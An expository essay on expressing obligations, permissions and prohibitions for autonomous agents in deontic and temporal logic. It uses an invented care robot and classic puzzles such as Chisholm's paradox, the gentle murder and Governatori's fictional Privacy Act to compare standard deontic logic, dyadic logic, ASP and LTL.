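# Expressing obligations, permissions and prohibitions for autonomous agents in deontic and temporal logic

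## Norms, runs and models: the concepts needed

Deontic logic deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. According to Hansen and van der Torre's *Deontic Logic in Computer Science* (2008), Georg Henrik von Wright founded it in 1951 by observing that obligation relates to permission as necessity relates to possibility. Temporal logic deals with what holds at different times, and engineers use it to specify how programs and machines should behave. Both are used in designing autonomous agents such as self-driving cars and nursing robots, which act among people and so are subject to ethical, social and legal rules. To prove that such a machine obeys a rule, an engineer needs a precise statement of the rule and a mathematical model of the machine. A program called a model checker can then search the model for behaviour that breaks the rule.

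### Norms and constraints

In *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum distinguish hard constraints, which cannot be violated in reality, from soft constraints, which ought to hold but sometimes don't. A person's age never goes down, so an entry in a personnel database in which it does is wrong. But a borrower may fail to return a library book within three weeks, and a bank account may fall below zero, even though neither should happen. A library's system needs to keep track of overdue books, so its designer must not make the three-week rule a condition on every record. In the authors' formalisation, borrowing a book creates an obligation to return it within three weeks. If the borrower fails to do so, a special proposition that marks the violation becomes true, and this implies a new obligation to pay a fine of $2.

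A norm is a soft rule of this kind. It makes something obligatory, forbidden or permitted. An agent can break an obligation or a prohibition, but nothing it does counts as breaking a permission. A breach has consequences, but the system carries on.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, similarly separate an agent's obligations from its mission. A car's mission may be to get from A to B without collisions, while its obligations limit how it does so and may go unfulfilled. They also give a logical reason not to treat "obligatory" as a synonym of "necessary". Whatever is necessary is true, so if obligation worked the same way, every obligation would be fulfilled. There would also be no sensible answer to what the agent should do after a breach, because "p is necessary and p is false" is a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction.

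Software can make some breaches impossible. Bench-Capon, in *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms*, notes that agent-based techniques often rely on this, and also discusses sanctions and rewards. A rule that nobody can break is more like a rule of chess than a law. Verification also requires a model that allows for violations. If the engineer leaves out every state in which the robot breaks a rule, the model checker will report that the robot never breaks it, regardless of how the robot actually behaves.

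### Obligation, prohibition and two sorts of permission

In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action*, von Wright distinguishes commands, permissions and prohibitions by whether something ought to, may or must not be done. "Ought" and "must not" are interdefinable, so a prohibition on opening the window is an obligation to leave it unopened. He leaves open whether "may" and "must not" are too, and keeps a separate symbol for permission.

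Most norms of practical interest carry a condition. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write O(p|q) for "when q is true, p is obligatory". An agent violates O(p|q) at any moment at which q is true and p is not. A prohibition of p under the condition q is then O(¬p|q), with ¬ for "not". (Many authors abbreviate prohibition as F, a letter that temporal logic needs for something else.)

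Weak permission is the absence of a prohibition, ¬O(¬p|q). If no rule mentions the kitchen, a robot has weak permission to be there. For strong permission, von Wright, in the passage that Hansen and van der Torre quote, required that the act be not forbidden and also "subject to norm", meaning that somebody has laid down a rule about it. A common way to make this precise is to treat a strong permission as an explicit exception. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, in *Permissive and Regulative Norms in Deontic Logic*, define obligations with exceptions this way: something is obligatory if it follows from the norms that create obligations and no strong permission to the contrary exists. A sign that allows staff to use a door lifts a general ban for staff, but changes nothing in a building where anyone may use any door. Staff who never go near the door violate nothing, which is why Neufeld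 and colleagues treat permissions as norms that nobody can violate.

### The care robot

The example is an invented robot that looks after one elderly resident at home. It moves between rooms, receives a signal when the resident falls, tracks medication and can message a nurse or relatives. Five norms apply to it.

- **R1.** It must not be in the bedroom without the resident's consent.
- **R2.** During a fall alarm it may be in the bedroom.
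- **R3.** If it is in the bedroom with neither consent nor an alarm, it must leave within two steps.
- **R4.** If the resident has missed medication, it must notify the nurse within five steps.
- **R5.** It must notify nobody while the resident has asked for privacy.

R1 and R5 are prohibitions, and R4 is an obligation with a deadline. R2 is a strong permission. Without it, R1 would keep the robot outside while the resident lay on the bedroom floor. R3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that takes effect when the robot violates another obligation, here the one in R1. R4 and R5 can conflict, since a resident may ask for privacy and then forget a tablet.

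R1 covers two cases, as von Wright noticed of "smoking prohibited", which requires a smoker to put the cigarette out and a non-smoker not to light one. R1 likewise forbids a robot in the hall to enter, and also applies to a robot already inside. If the resident withdraws consent while the robot is at the bedside and no alarm is sounding, the robot is in breach without having moved. R3 then gives it two steps to leave.

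### Transition systems and runs

A labelled transition system describes how something can behave. It consists of states, some of them marked as initial; a relation that determines which states can follow which; and a labelling that assigns to each state the basic statements true in it. One state of the care robot might carry the labels "in the bedroom" and "consent given", and another only "in the bedroom". A state usually has several successors because both the robot and the resident have options. A move from a state to a successor is called a step, which is the unit used for counting in R3 and R4.

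A run is an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that starts in an initial state and follows the transition relation at every step. If a run stops, for example because someone switches the machine off, we can make it infinite by repeating its last state forever, following the convention in *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985).

Neufeld and colleagues use a richer structure, the labelled Markov decision process, because they study reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how to behave from numerical rewards. This structure adds actions, a probability for each outcome of each action, and the rewards. Removing the rewards and keeping only which moves have a probability above zero leaves a labelled transition system. Neufeld and colleagues also point out that labels on states do not record what the agent does, a limitation that applies to labelled transition systems too.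 For example, the labels may not show whether a driver at a red light is stopping, or whether the driver is drinking. For the care robot, the remedy is to add a label for sending a message, which is true in the state where the robot sends it.

### The temporal operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds statements about a single run from the labels, the connectives "and", "or" and "not", and a few temporal operators. Branching-time logics such as CTL* add two quantifiers over the runs that start from a given state.

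| Operator | Name | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| G p | always | p holds now and at every later moment | The robot stays upright for good. |
| F p | eventually | p holds now or at some later moment | The robot docks at its charger sooner or later. |
| X p | next | p holds one step from now | At the next step the door is open. |
| p U q | until | q holds at some moment, and p holds at every moment before it | The hall light stays on until the robot docks, and the robot does dock. |
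| p R q | release | q holds up to and including the moment p first holds, or for ever if p never does | The medicine cabinet stays locked until someone enters the code; if nobody does, it stays locked. |
| A φ | all runs | φ is true of every run from here | Whatever happens, the robot docks. |
| E φ | some run | φ is true of at least one run from here | There is a way for things to go on which the robot docks. |

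In LTL, U ("until") requires the awaited event to occur, whereas "until" in everyday English often leaves this open. R ("release") does not require the event to occur. For both operators, the future includes the moment of evaluation, so F p is already true if p is true now.

These operators capture only part of what people ordinarily say about agents. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compare four statements about a car: that it will eventually change lanes, that it can, that it sees to it that it does, and that it ought to. The statement with "will" is AF applied to the lane change. The closest formula for "can" is EF, but EF is weaker than ability because it holds even if the car ends up in the other lane only on a run where it skids on a slippery patch. The table has no operator for "sees to it that" or "ought". Temporal logic can still describe the runs on which an agent behaves as it ought to,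 and much of the engineering work uses it this way.

### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished two types of property that one has to prove about a program. A safety property states that something will not happen. In his running example, one process puts messages into a buffer of limited size and another takes them out. The safety property is that the first never puts a message into a full buffer and the second never takes one from an empty buffer. A liveness property states that something must happen, for instance that a program with correct input terminates. Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do. Both properties concern programs and their executions, not norms, although "allowed" and "must" sound deontic.

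Alpern and Schneider supplied the definition of liveness now in standard use and set it beside a matching definition of safety. A property, for them, is a set of infinite sequences of states, and a system has the property if all its runs belong to the set. The definitions are then:

- P is a **safety property** if every sequence outside P has some finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
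- P is a **liveness property** if every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation that lies in P.

Whenever a run violates a safety property, there is an identifiable point by which the violation is certain. A liveness property such as "eventually the nurse is told" has no such point, because after any number of silent steps there is still a continuation in which the message is sent. A continuation here is any sequence of states, including those the system cannot produce. "Eventually the nurse is told" is therefore a liveness property even for a robot whose broken radio means it will never tell the nurse anything.

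Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. "The hall light stays on until the robot docks" combines a safety part (the light does not go out before the robot has docked) with a liveness part (the robot docks). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

The distinction matters in practice because safety and liveness require different kinds of proof. A safety proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Lamport's invariant was that the number of messages in the buffer stays between zero and the buffer's capacity. A liveness proof shows that progress cannot stall for ever, typically by finding a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot do so for ever. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) draws the same contrast using automata that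 read a run state by state. An automaton for a safety property rejects a run by getting stuck after finitely many states, while one for a liveness property never gets stuck.

Safety in this sense is stricter about breaches than most norms are, because the "bad thing" has to be irremediable. Once the robot stands in the bedroom with neither consent nor alarm, the run has failed the requirement "never in the bedroom without consent or alarm", and nothing the robot does afterwards repairs that. Yet R3 still distinguishes a robot that leaves at once from one that stays all night. Both runs violate the safety property, so a verifier who checks only that property cannot tell them apart.

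"Safety" here always has the meaning that Alpern and Schneider gave it. Some papers instead use "the safety fragment" of LTL for the formulas without U. Neufeld and colleagues do so, and list X, G and F as the remaining operators. But the absence of U is not a reliable test for safety. F p is a liveness property for any p that can be true at all, because however long p has failed to hold, it may still hold later. F p is also by definition an abbreviation of "true U p", so banning U while keeping F achieves little. The formulas that Neufeld and colleagues' basic algorithm produces are safety properties on any definition, because they only exclude certain states permanently.

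All of this applies to a model, and any model of a real robot is a simplification. Positions in a flat vary continuously, sensors make errors, and residents behave unpredictably. A transition system that recorded everything would be far too large to search, so the engineer merges states and discards detail until a model checker can handle the model. Often the engineer uses an over-approximating abstraction, which keeps every behaviour of the real system but may add some that the real system lacks. Which norms like R1 to R5 can an engineer prove on such a model and then rely on in the real robot?

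## Standard deontic logic and the duties that follow a violation

R3 applies only when the robot has already broken R1. People easily understand such duties. They know that a driver who has caused a collision must stop, and they don't infer that drivers ought to cause collisions. Logicians have found these duties surprisingly hard to express formally. The usual starting point is standard deontic logic (SDL), the most cited and studied system in the field according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006). In SDL, four ordinary sentences about a man and his neighbours produce a contradiction.

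### Truth in all ideal worlds

SDL is propositional logic with one added operator, O. Its formulas are true or false at possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way for things to be. For a robot, this can be a state or a whole run. Each world has a set of worlds that are ideal from its standpoint, in which everything obligatory at the original world is true. Then:

- O p is true at a world if p is true in all the worlds that are ideal from there.
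- P p ("p is permitted") abbreviates ¬O¬p, so it is true if p is true in at least one ideal world.
- p is forbidden if O¬p is true, so that p is true in no ideal world.

P is weak permission. SDL cannot mark an explicit permission such as R2. It also cannot represent matters that the rules leave undecided, because one of its theorems is that everything is obligatory, forbidden or optional.

SDL's "if … then" is the material conditional, so p → q is false only when p is true and q is false, and it is true whenever p is false. The logic of O rests on two axioms and a rule. Axiom K is O(p → q) → (O p → O q). Axiom D is O p → P p, which means that p and ¬p are never both obligatory. The rule makes every theorem obligatory. Axiom D holds because SDL requires every world to have at least one ideal world. If O p and O¬p were both true at some world, p and ¬p would both have to be true in its ideal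 worlds, which is impossible.

The rule and K together yield the principle of inheritance, which states that if q follows logically from p, then O p implies O q. Alf Ross drew an awkward consequence from it in 1941. If a letter ought to be posted, then it ought to be posted or burned, and burning it would fulfill this second obligation. Some logicians reject inheritance for this reason, while others think the conclusion is true but misleading to say.

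Necessity has the same form of semantics, with "possible" in place of "ideal". Necessity implies truth because every world is possible from its own standpoint, but a world need not be ideal from its own standpoint. If the robot is at the bedside uninvited, it is somewhere else in every ideal world, so it is violating an obligation to be elsewhere. Even the principle O(O p → p), that obligations ought to be fulfilled, is not a theorem of SDL. Making it valid requires the added condition that each ideal world is ideal from its own standpoint.

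Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger independently discovered that obligation can still be defined from necessity using an extra proposition. In Kanger's version, d means that all normative demands are met, and O p is defined as □(d → p), where □ means "necessarily". In Anderson's version, s means that some demand has been violated, and O p is defined as □(¬p → s), meaning that failing to do p necessarily brings a violation. If we add the axiom that d is possible, every theorem of SDL becomes provable. The violation marker in Meyer and colleagues' library example has the same role as s. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object to this strategy because they want concepts such as agency and obligation to be operators of the logic, without a new proposition for every situation.

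### Chisholm's four sentences

Roderick Chisholm published his puzzle in 1963. Jones's neighbours need help, and:

- Jones ought to go and help them: O g.
- It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them that he is coming: O(g → t).
- If he does not go, he ought not to tell them that he is coming: ¬g → O¬t.
- He does not go: ¬g.

Nothing is wrong with this story. The sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the others, so a good formalisation should have both features. The formulas above are already inconsistent:

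1. By K, O(g → t) gives O g → O t. Since O g is true, so is O t.
2. From ¬g and ¬g → O¬t we get O¬t.
3. By D, O t implies ¬O¬t, which contradicts step 2.

The two conditional sentences have O in different places, so the obvious remedy is to move it. There are four combinations.

| If he goes, he tells them | If he does not go, he does not tell them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | Contradiction |
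| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | The formula for not going follows from O g |
| g → O t | ¬g → O¬t | The formula for going follows from ¬g |
| g → O t | O(¬g → ¬t) | Both conditional formulas are redundant |

Jones goes in every ideal world, so ¬g is false there and any conditional that begins with ¬g is true. O g therefore implies both O(¬g → ¬t) and O(¬g → t), and Jones cannot learn from them what to do if he stays at home. The same happens if an engineer writes R1 as O¬b, with b for "the robot is in the bedroom", and R3 as O(b → l), with l for "it is outside within two steps". R3 then follows from R1, and so does the opposite rule that a robot in the bedroom must stay there.

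According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, almost everyone in the field now accepts Chisholm's conclusion that no combination of a one-place O and the material conditional can express a contrary-to-duty obligation.

### Duties about the same moment

Recording when each obligation is in force looks like a promising way to avoid the paradox. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* has an example, adapted from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, in which you promise a friend on Monday to help her on Friday, and you always see her on Saturdays. If you keep the promise, you ought not to apologise on Saturday, and if you break it, you ought to. Before Friday, your duty is to help and not apologise. By Saturday, if you have broken the promise, it is too late to help and your duty is to apologise. The duty not to apologise and the duty to apologise are therefore never in force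 at the same time. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) notes that many attempts to solve Chisholm's puzzle work along these lines.

Accounting for time also removes a less serious problem, known as the pragmatic oddity. Without time, SDL lets us combine the duty to keep the promise with the duty to apologise for breaking it, and conclude that we ought to do both, which is consistent but absurd.

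But some duties that follow a violation concern the same moment as the duty violated. James Forrester's case of 1984, usually called the gentle murder, has three premises:

- Doe ought not to kill his mother: O¬k.
- If he does kill her, he ought to kill her gently: k → O m.
- He kills her: k.

An older revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry gives the derivation. From k and k → O m we get O m. Killing someone gently is killing them, so m → k is a logical truth, and inheritance gives O k, which means that Doe ought to kill his mother. This conclusion is unacceptable in itself, and by D it also contradicts O¬k. The killing and the gentle killing are the same event, so time labels cannot distinguish them. To block the argument within SDL, we have to give up either inheritance or the step from k and k → O m to O m.

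R3 can have the same problem. If "leave" means "be in the bedroom now and outside it later", then leaving implies being in the bedroom, so a duty to leave implies a duty to be there, contrary to R1. This particular problem disappears if R3 instead requires the robot to be outside within two steps, which it can achieve from anywhere, but no such rewording is available for Doe.

### Ranking the worlds

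SDL divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal but doesn't distinguish among the non-ideal ones, which are the worlds that contrary-to-duty obligations are about. In 1969, Bengt Hansson proposed ranking all worlds from better to worse and making obligation a relation between two propositions, an approach called dyadic deontic logic. O(q|p) is true when q is true in all the best of the worlds where p is true. An unconditional obligation O q is the special case O(q|⊤), where ⊤ is any tautology, so q has to be true in all the best worlds overall. Prakken and Sergot later took up the approach in *Dyadic deontic logic and contrary-to-duty obligations*.

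For Jones, we can rank the worlds from best to worst as follows: he goes and tells his neighbours, he neither goes nor tells them, he goes without telling them, and he tells them but stays at home. He goes in the best world, so O g is true. He tells them in the best world in which he goes, so O(t|g) is true. He doesn't tell them in the best world in which he doesn't go, so O(¬t|¬g) is true. All three formulas are compatible with his staying at home.

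For the robot, suppose that there is neither consent nor an alarm, and let each world cover the present moment and the next two steps. Three worlds are enough for this example.

| Rank | What the robot does | R1 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | It stays out of the bedroom throughout | Kept | Does not apply |
| Middle | It is in the bedroom and gets out within two steps | Broken | Kept |
| Worst | It is in the bedroom and stays there | Broken | Broken |

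The robot is outside the bedroom in the best world, so O(¬b|⊤) is true, which is R1 for this situation. In the better of the two b-worlds it gets out in time, so O(l|b) is true, which is R3. Neither norm follows from the other. If we swap the middle and worst worlds, R1 still holds, but a robot in the bedroom now ought to stay there. The ranking also separates a brief intrusion from a long one, which the safety property "never in the bedroom without consent or alarm" cannot do. (Temporal specifications can mark the same difference as full and weak compliance.)

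The gentle murder case is also consistent. Among the worlds in which Doe kills his mother, the best are those in which he does it gently, so O(m|k) is true alongside O(¬k|⊤). Inheritance still holds within a fixed condition and gives O(k|k), which says that he ought to kill her given that he kills her. This formula is true for any k in this semantics, because every best k-world is a k-world, and it does not imply a duty to kill.

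The engineer has to supply the ranking, and R1 and R3 determine only part of it. They do not settle whether one long stay in the bedroom is worse than three short ones, or whether an intrusion of two steps is worse than one of a single step. The dyadic operator also does not represent time, so the two steps of R3 appear only in the meaning assigned to the letter l.

### Two kinds of detachment

A robot at the bedside needs to know what it ought to do now. This means getting from a conditional obligation to an unconditional one, and there are two ways to do so:

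- **Factual detachment:** from p and O(q|p), infer O q.
- **Deontic detachment:** from O p and O(q|p), infer O q.

Deontic and factual detachment both look reasonable, but they conflict in Chisholm's story. Jones ought to go to help his neighbours, and if he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, so by deontic detachment he ought to tell them. But if he does not go, he ought not to tell them, and he is not going, so by factual detachment he ought not to tell them.

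Deontic detachment is valid in Hansson's semantics. If the best worlds are all p-worlds, they are also the best p-worlds, so any q that is true in all the best p-worlds is true in all the best worlds overall. Factual detachment fails because Jones's being at home does not change which worlds are best. The rationale is that Jones's intention to do wrong does not excuse him from duties that depend on his doing right. But if no fact can turn O(¬t|¬g) into an unconditional duty not to tell, it is hard to see how the conditional duty is of use to him.

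Philosophers who prefer factual detachment usually read the conditional as a counterfactual, "if Jones were not to go, it would be obligatory that he not tell". Chisholm's sentences are then consistent and independent. But on this reading, Doe becomes obliged to kill his mother gently merely because he is going to kill her, even though he could still refrain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, Judith DeCew similarly objected that while I can still keep a promise, the fact that I won't does not mean that I ought to apologise. The counterfactual reading doesn't remove the pragmatic oddity either.

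A common compromise permits factual detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. Jones then ought to go and tell while he can still go, but ought not to tell once it is too late. However, this compromise cannot simply be added to Hansson's logic. Once it is settled that Jones is staying at home, restricted factual detachment gives O¬t, while O g and O(t|g) still give O t. Either the duty to go has to lapse when going becomes impossible, or there must be two kinds of "ought". If duties lapse, something else has to record that Jones broke one. Otherwise R1 would disappear as soon as the robot is found in the bedroom.

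José Carmo and Andrew Jones's 2002 system has two kinds of "ought". Ideal obligations depend on what is fixed whatever the agents decide, and actual obligations depend on what is fixed given their decisions. Someone who has decided to break a promise has an ideal obligation to keep it and not apologise, but an actual obligation to apologise. An obligation detaches only if it can still be either fulfilled or violated. Without this condition, the harmless O(b|b) would become a duty to be in the bedroom as soon as the robot was there. The Internet Encyclopedia objects that the theory makes duties too easy to escape, since deciding to break a promise should not cancel your obligation when you can change your mind until Friday.

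This objection matters in practice for autonomous agents. If a designer treats the controller's current plan as settled fact, a robot that plans to enter the bedroom acquires a duty to leave quickly and loses its actual duty to keep out. It is safer to treat as settled only the past, the present and whatever the robot physically cannot change. Kjos-Hanssen (2017), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, also identified a clash among the system's formal conditions, and Carmo and Jones published a revised version in 2022.

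### When duties conflict

Suppose the resident has missed a tablet and asked for privacy, and the five steps that R4 allows are almost up. R4 requires the robot to notify the nurse now (O n), and R5 forbids it (O¬n). These two are inconsistent by axiom D, so any statement follows from them, even one unrelated to duties. Yet two clumsily drafted rules can easily produce this situation, just as a person can make two incompatible promises.

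We could drop D, which would allow a world to have no ideal worlds. O n and O¬n could then both be true at such a world, but everything would be obligatory there, since anything is true of all the members of an empty set. This result is called deontic explosion, and it can also be derived within the logic in two steps. "If n, then if not n, then q" is a tautology for any q, so inheritance takes us from O n to O(¬n → q). K and O¬n then give O q. For example, the robot ought to unlock the front door and also ought to keep it locked.

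Dropping D does not solve Chisholm's puzzle either, as the Internet Encyclopedia points out. Jones would still have two contradictory duties, although his story contains no dilemma, and the pragmatic oddity would remain.

To keep a conflict from spreading, another principle has to be weakened. Some logics drop the step from O p and O q to O(p ∧ q), some restrict inheritance, and in others a contradiction no longer implies everything. All of them lose useful inferences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, I have promised one friend that I will meet Jones and another that I won't. I also ought to visit Tom, and ought to give him a letter if I do. The letter has nothing to do with Jones, but in each of these weakened logics I can no longer infer that I ought to deliver it. Adaptive logics were designed to avoid this by suspending the principles of SDL only for obligations that conflict.

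Most conflicts are also less direct than one between n and ¬n. A robot may have to be at its charger and at the resident's side at the same time, which is a conflict only because the charger and the resident are in different rooms. Such a conflict still leads to a contradiction if two duties combine into a duty to do both and "ought" implies "can".

One can also keep D and treat SDL as a logic of what an agent ought to do all things considered. R4 and R5 are then only provisional duties, and one must first choose between them using something outside SDL, such as a priority ordering.

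### The same cases in later systems

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre's input/output logic, introduced in 2000, represents a norm as a pair consisting of a condition and what it makes obligatory, rather than as a statement that is true or false. The logic takes facts as input and produces obligations as output, and further rules determine how norms may be combined. Chisholm's norms become (⊤, g), (g, t) and (¬g, ¬t). If the input is ¬g, the output contains g and ¬t. It also contains t only if the chosen rules allow an output to trigger another norm, so the designer decides how much deontic detachment there is. The oddity returns if outputs may be joined together, because Jones then ought to go without telling anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a different problem. Since obligations exist only as outputs, it is unclear how to embed them in longer sentences, such as "it is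 permitted that p be obligatory", or how to combine them with logics of knowledge and agency.

In defeasible logics, a conclusion holds unless contrary information turns up. Daniel Bonevac applied such a logic to contrary-to-duty cases in 1998, giving factual detachment precedence over deontic detachment. Once we learn that Jones is staying at home, we withdraw the conclusion that he ought to tell, which avoids the contradiction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, this may not adequately capture the difference between a violated duty and a defeated one. A fall alarm defeats R1, so a robot that then enters the bedroom has done nothing wrong. If it enters without an alarm, R1 is still in force and the robot has violated it.

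Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, consider a case with both a contrary-to-duty norm and an exception. A cottage must not have a fence; if it has one, the fence must be white; and if the cottage is by the sea, a fence is allowed. SDL cannot handle the first two rules once there is a fence, because a duty to have a white fence implies a duty to have a fence, just as a duty to kill gently implies a duty to kill. They use answer set programming (ASP), in which a programmer writes rules and a solver computes the sets of facts that satisfy them. Some of the rules are weak constraints, which the solver may break at a penalty, and it looks for the solutions with the lowest penalties. A contrary-to-duty norm becomes a penalty for any solution in which the agent has violated its original duty and the secondary duty is missing.

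With a fence by the sea, the solver found two solutions, and neither required the fence to be white. Hatschka and colleagues report that other combinations also gave the expected results. Their program keeps a version of axiom D but leaves out much of the rest of SDL to avoid its paradoxes. It also excludes any solution in which the agent does something forbidden, so if there is an illicit fence inland, the solution omits the prohibition and includes a penalty for the breach. This is enough for choosing the least bad action, but anyone who wants a record of which norms the agent broke has to recover it from the penalties. Hatschka and colleagues list Chisholm's and Forrester's puzzles in the same class as the fence puzzle, but work through only the fence puzzle.

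*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* represents the norms in Chisholm's puzzle as constraints that other constraints can pre-empt, and reports that the contradiction does not arise. A pre-empted constraint looks more like a defeated duty than a violated one, so the objection to Bonevac may apply here too.

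## Writing a norm as a condition on runs

Many researchers write norms directly in LTL, which represents time and is accepted as input by model checkers, although it has no operator for obligation. Standard deontic logic has that operator but does not represent time. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) uses LTL for the moral and social norms of agents whose actions have uncertain outcomes, and people who check business processes against regulations also use it.

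In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori (2014) objected that these researchers had adopted temporal logic because model checking works well in industry, without asking whether the logic can represent obligations and prohibitions. His paper started a dispute about whether LTL can express norms.

### An invented Privacy Act

Governatori's test case is a fictional statute based on Australian privacy law. It has three sections:

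1. Nobody may collect personal information unless a court order authorises it.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

The Act defines personal and medical information so that they do not overlap. Suppose a company without a court order collects both kinds, notices its mistake and destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses the collection of personal information, but the company never had permission for it, since a permitted collection would need no excuse. The ban on collecting medical information was therefore in force the whole time, and the company broke it.

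Governatori put this case to about a dozen legal professionals, including corporate counsel, high court judges and law professors, and all agreed without hesitation that collecting the medical information was illegal. He calls this a "pseudo empirical validation" because only a court or a similar authority could settle the matter. His critics read the Act the same way, so the disagreement is only about logic.

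To translate the Act into LTL, Governatori distinguished two kinds of obligation. The content of a maintenance obligation must hold at every moment while the obligation is in force, and that of an achievement obligation must hold at least once in that time. Prohibitions fit the maintenance pattern, so he wrote the ban on collecting personal information as G¬personal. Weak permission is the absence of such a ban, ¬G¬personal, which is equivalent to F personal, so he expressed permission with F ("eventually").

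This first attempt needed two repairs. Given a court order, G¬personal and F personal contradict each other, so Governatori restricted the ban to cases without an order. The defence in Section 2 was harder. The obvious formula begins "if G¬personal and personal", which can never be true, because an act that never happens cannot be happening now. He therefore added an operator for compensation, written ⊗. A run satisfies p ⊗ q if p always holds, or if p fails at some moment and q holds then or later. The finished translation has four formulas:

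- **N1:** ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroyed)
- **N2:** order → F personal
- **N3:** G¬personal → G¬medical
- **N4:** F personal → F medical

In one run, there is never a court order, the company collects both kinds of information at one moment, and it destroys the personal information at the next. N1 is true because the destruction follows the collection. N2 is true because there is no order. N3 is true because the company did collect personal information, which makes the "if" part false. N4 is true because the company collected medical information as well. All four formulas hold at every moment, so the run counts as compliant even though the company broke the law.

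In *No Time for Compliance*, Governatori and Hashmi (2015) used a similar example to argue against using LTL to check business processes. In the abstract of a later talk, Governatori still maintained that temporal logic either misses parts of normative reasoning or gives results that conflict with the expected legal outcome.

### Sorting the runs instead

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the example discredits only one translation, in which "obligatory" means "always true" and "permitted" means "eventually true". Taken literally, N2 means that anyone with a court order will collect personal information, so a company that obtains an order but decides not to use it does not satisfy N2. N4 means that anyone who will collect personal information will also collect medical information. N3 imposes nothing on a company that will collect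 personal information, legally or not, which is why the translated norms allow the illegal run.

They proposed to leave permission and obligation out of the formulas and to describe the runs themselves. Slightly shortened, their three formulas are:

| Kind of run | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical)) | Nobody ever collects anything without an order |
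| Weakly compliant | F(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroyed) ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical) | There is at least one illegal collection of personal information, destruction follows each of them, and nobody collects medical information without an order |
| Violating | F(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroyed))) | At some moment without an order, somebody collects medical information, or collects personal information that nobody ever destroys |

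Every run satisfies exactly one of these formulas. If a run is not violating, nobody collects medical information without an order, and destruction follows every illegal collection of personal information. Such a run is weakly compliant if it contains an illegal collection and fully compliant if it does not. In Governatori's run, the company collects medical information without an order, so the run is violating, as the lawyers said. The formulas use only standard LTL, with no operator for compensation.

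The weak point of these formulas is "F destroyed", which allows the company to destroy the data at any later time, even decades later. After any finite number of steps, the company could still destroy the data, so nobody can ever establish that it has failed to. Alechina and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a real law would set a time limit. They add that "not read until destroyed" would capture Section 2 better than a simple label for destruction.

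Governatori anticipated this kind of reply in his original paper. He conceded that he had refuted one formalisation, not LTL itself, and that one could always pick out the legal runs and then write formulas to fit them. But he thought this useless, because people would first have to work out for themselves which norms apply when and which runs violate them. He added that if the specification comes from the system's own runs, checking the system against it will always succeed and so be uninformative.

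The charge of circularity does not apply to the formulas in the table. Alechina and colleagues derived them from the text of the Act, and a real company's system could fail them. The complaint about human labour is fair, however. The hard part of the case is seeing that an excused act is still not a permitted one. That reasoning took place before anyone wrote a formula, and the formulas contain only its result. If the legislature allowed hospitals to collect personal information without an order, Section 3 would automatically let them collect medical information too. In LTL, somebody would have to notice this and then change all three formulas. (Programs can do some of this work, including the compiling of exceptions.)

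Governatori also defended his choice of F, arguing that if permission is the absence of a prohibition, and a prohibition is a G formula, then F is the natural choice and LTL has no other candidate. He added that a formalism without permissions cannot represent most real laws, since permissions help determine which prohibitions are in force. The table works without permissions only because a single observable fact, the court order, determines who has permission.

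Governatori also noted that SDL leads to the same paradox. A world in which the company has made amends for its violation still counts as legal, though less than ideal. If an act is permitted whenever it occurs in at least one legal world, then collecting personal information without an order is permitted, and by Section 3, so is collecting medical information. He conjectured that every logic that defines permission this way has a version of the problem.

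### Why no LTL formula is an obligation

Neufeld and colleagues later showed that each side was right about a different question. One question is whether LTL can have an operator that behaves as an obligation, which they call an explicit representation. The other is whether an LTL formula can describe the runs without violations, which they call an implicit representation. They proved that an explicit representation is impossible.

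Suppose there were an operator Ob(p, q) that stood for O(p|q), "when q is true, p is obligatory", and that a run satisfied the formula exactly when it complied with the norm. The proof also requires that at least one run complies with at least one obligation.

1. Take a run that complies with O(p|q). It satisfies Ob(p, q).
2. The negation, ¬Ob(p, q), must stand for "when q is true, p is not obligatory". This is a permission not to do p.
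3. No run can violate a permission, so our run complies with this one too, and therefore satisfies ¬Ob(p, q).
4. The run now satisfies both a formula and its negation, which is impossible.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, because that step applies the match between truth and compliance to the negated norm as well. If the match is required only for the obligation itself, G(q → p) provides it, since the formula is true of exactly the runs that comply with O(p|q). But the formula's negation, F(q ∧ ¬p), means that the agent breaks the norm at some point, whereas the negation of the obligation means that there is no such norm.

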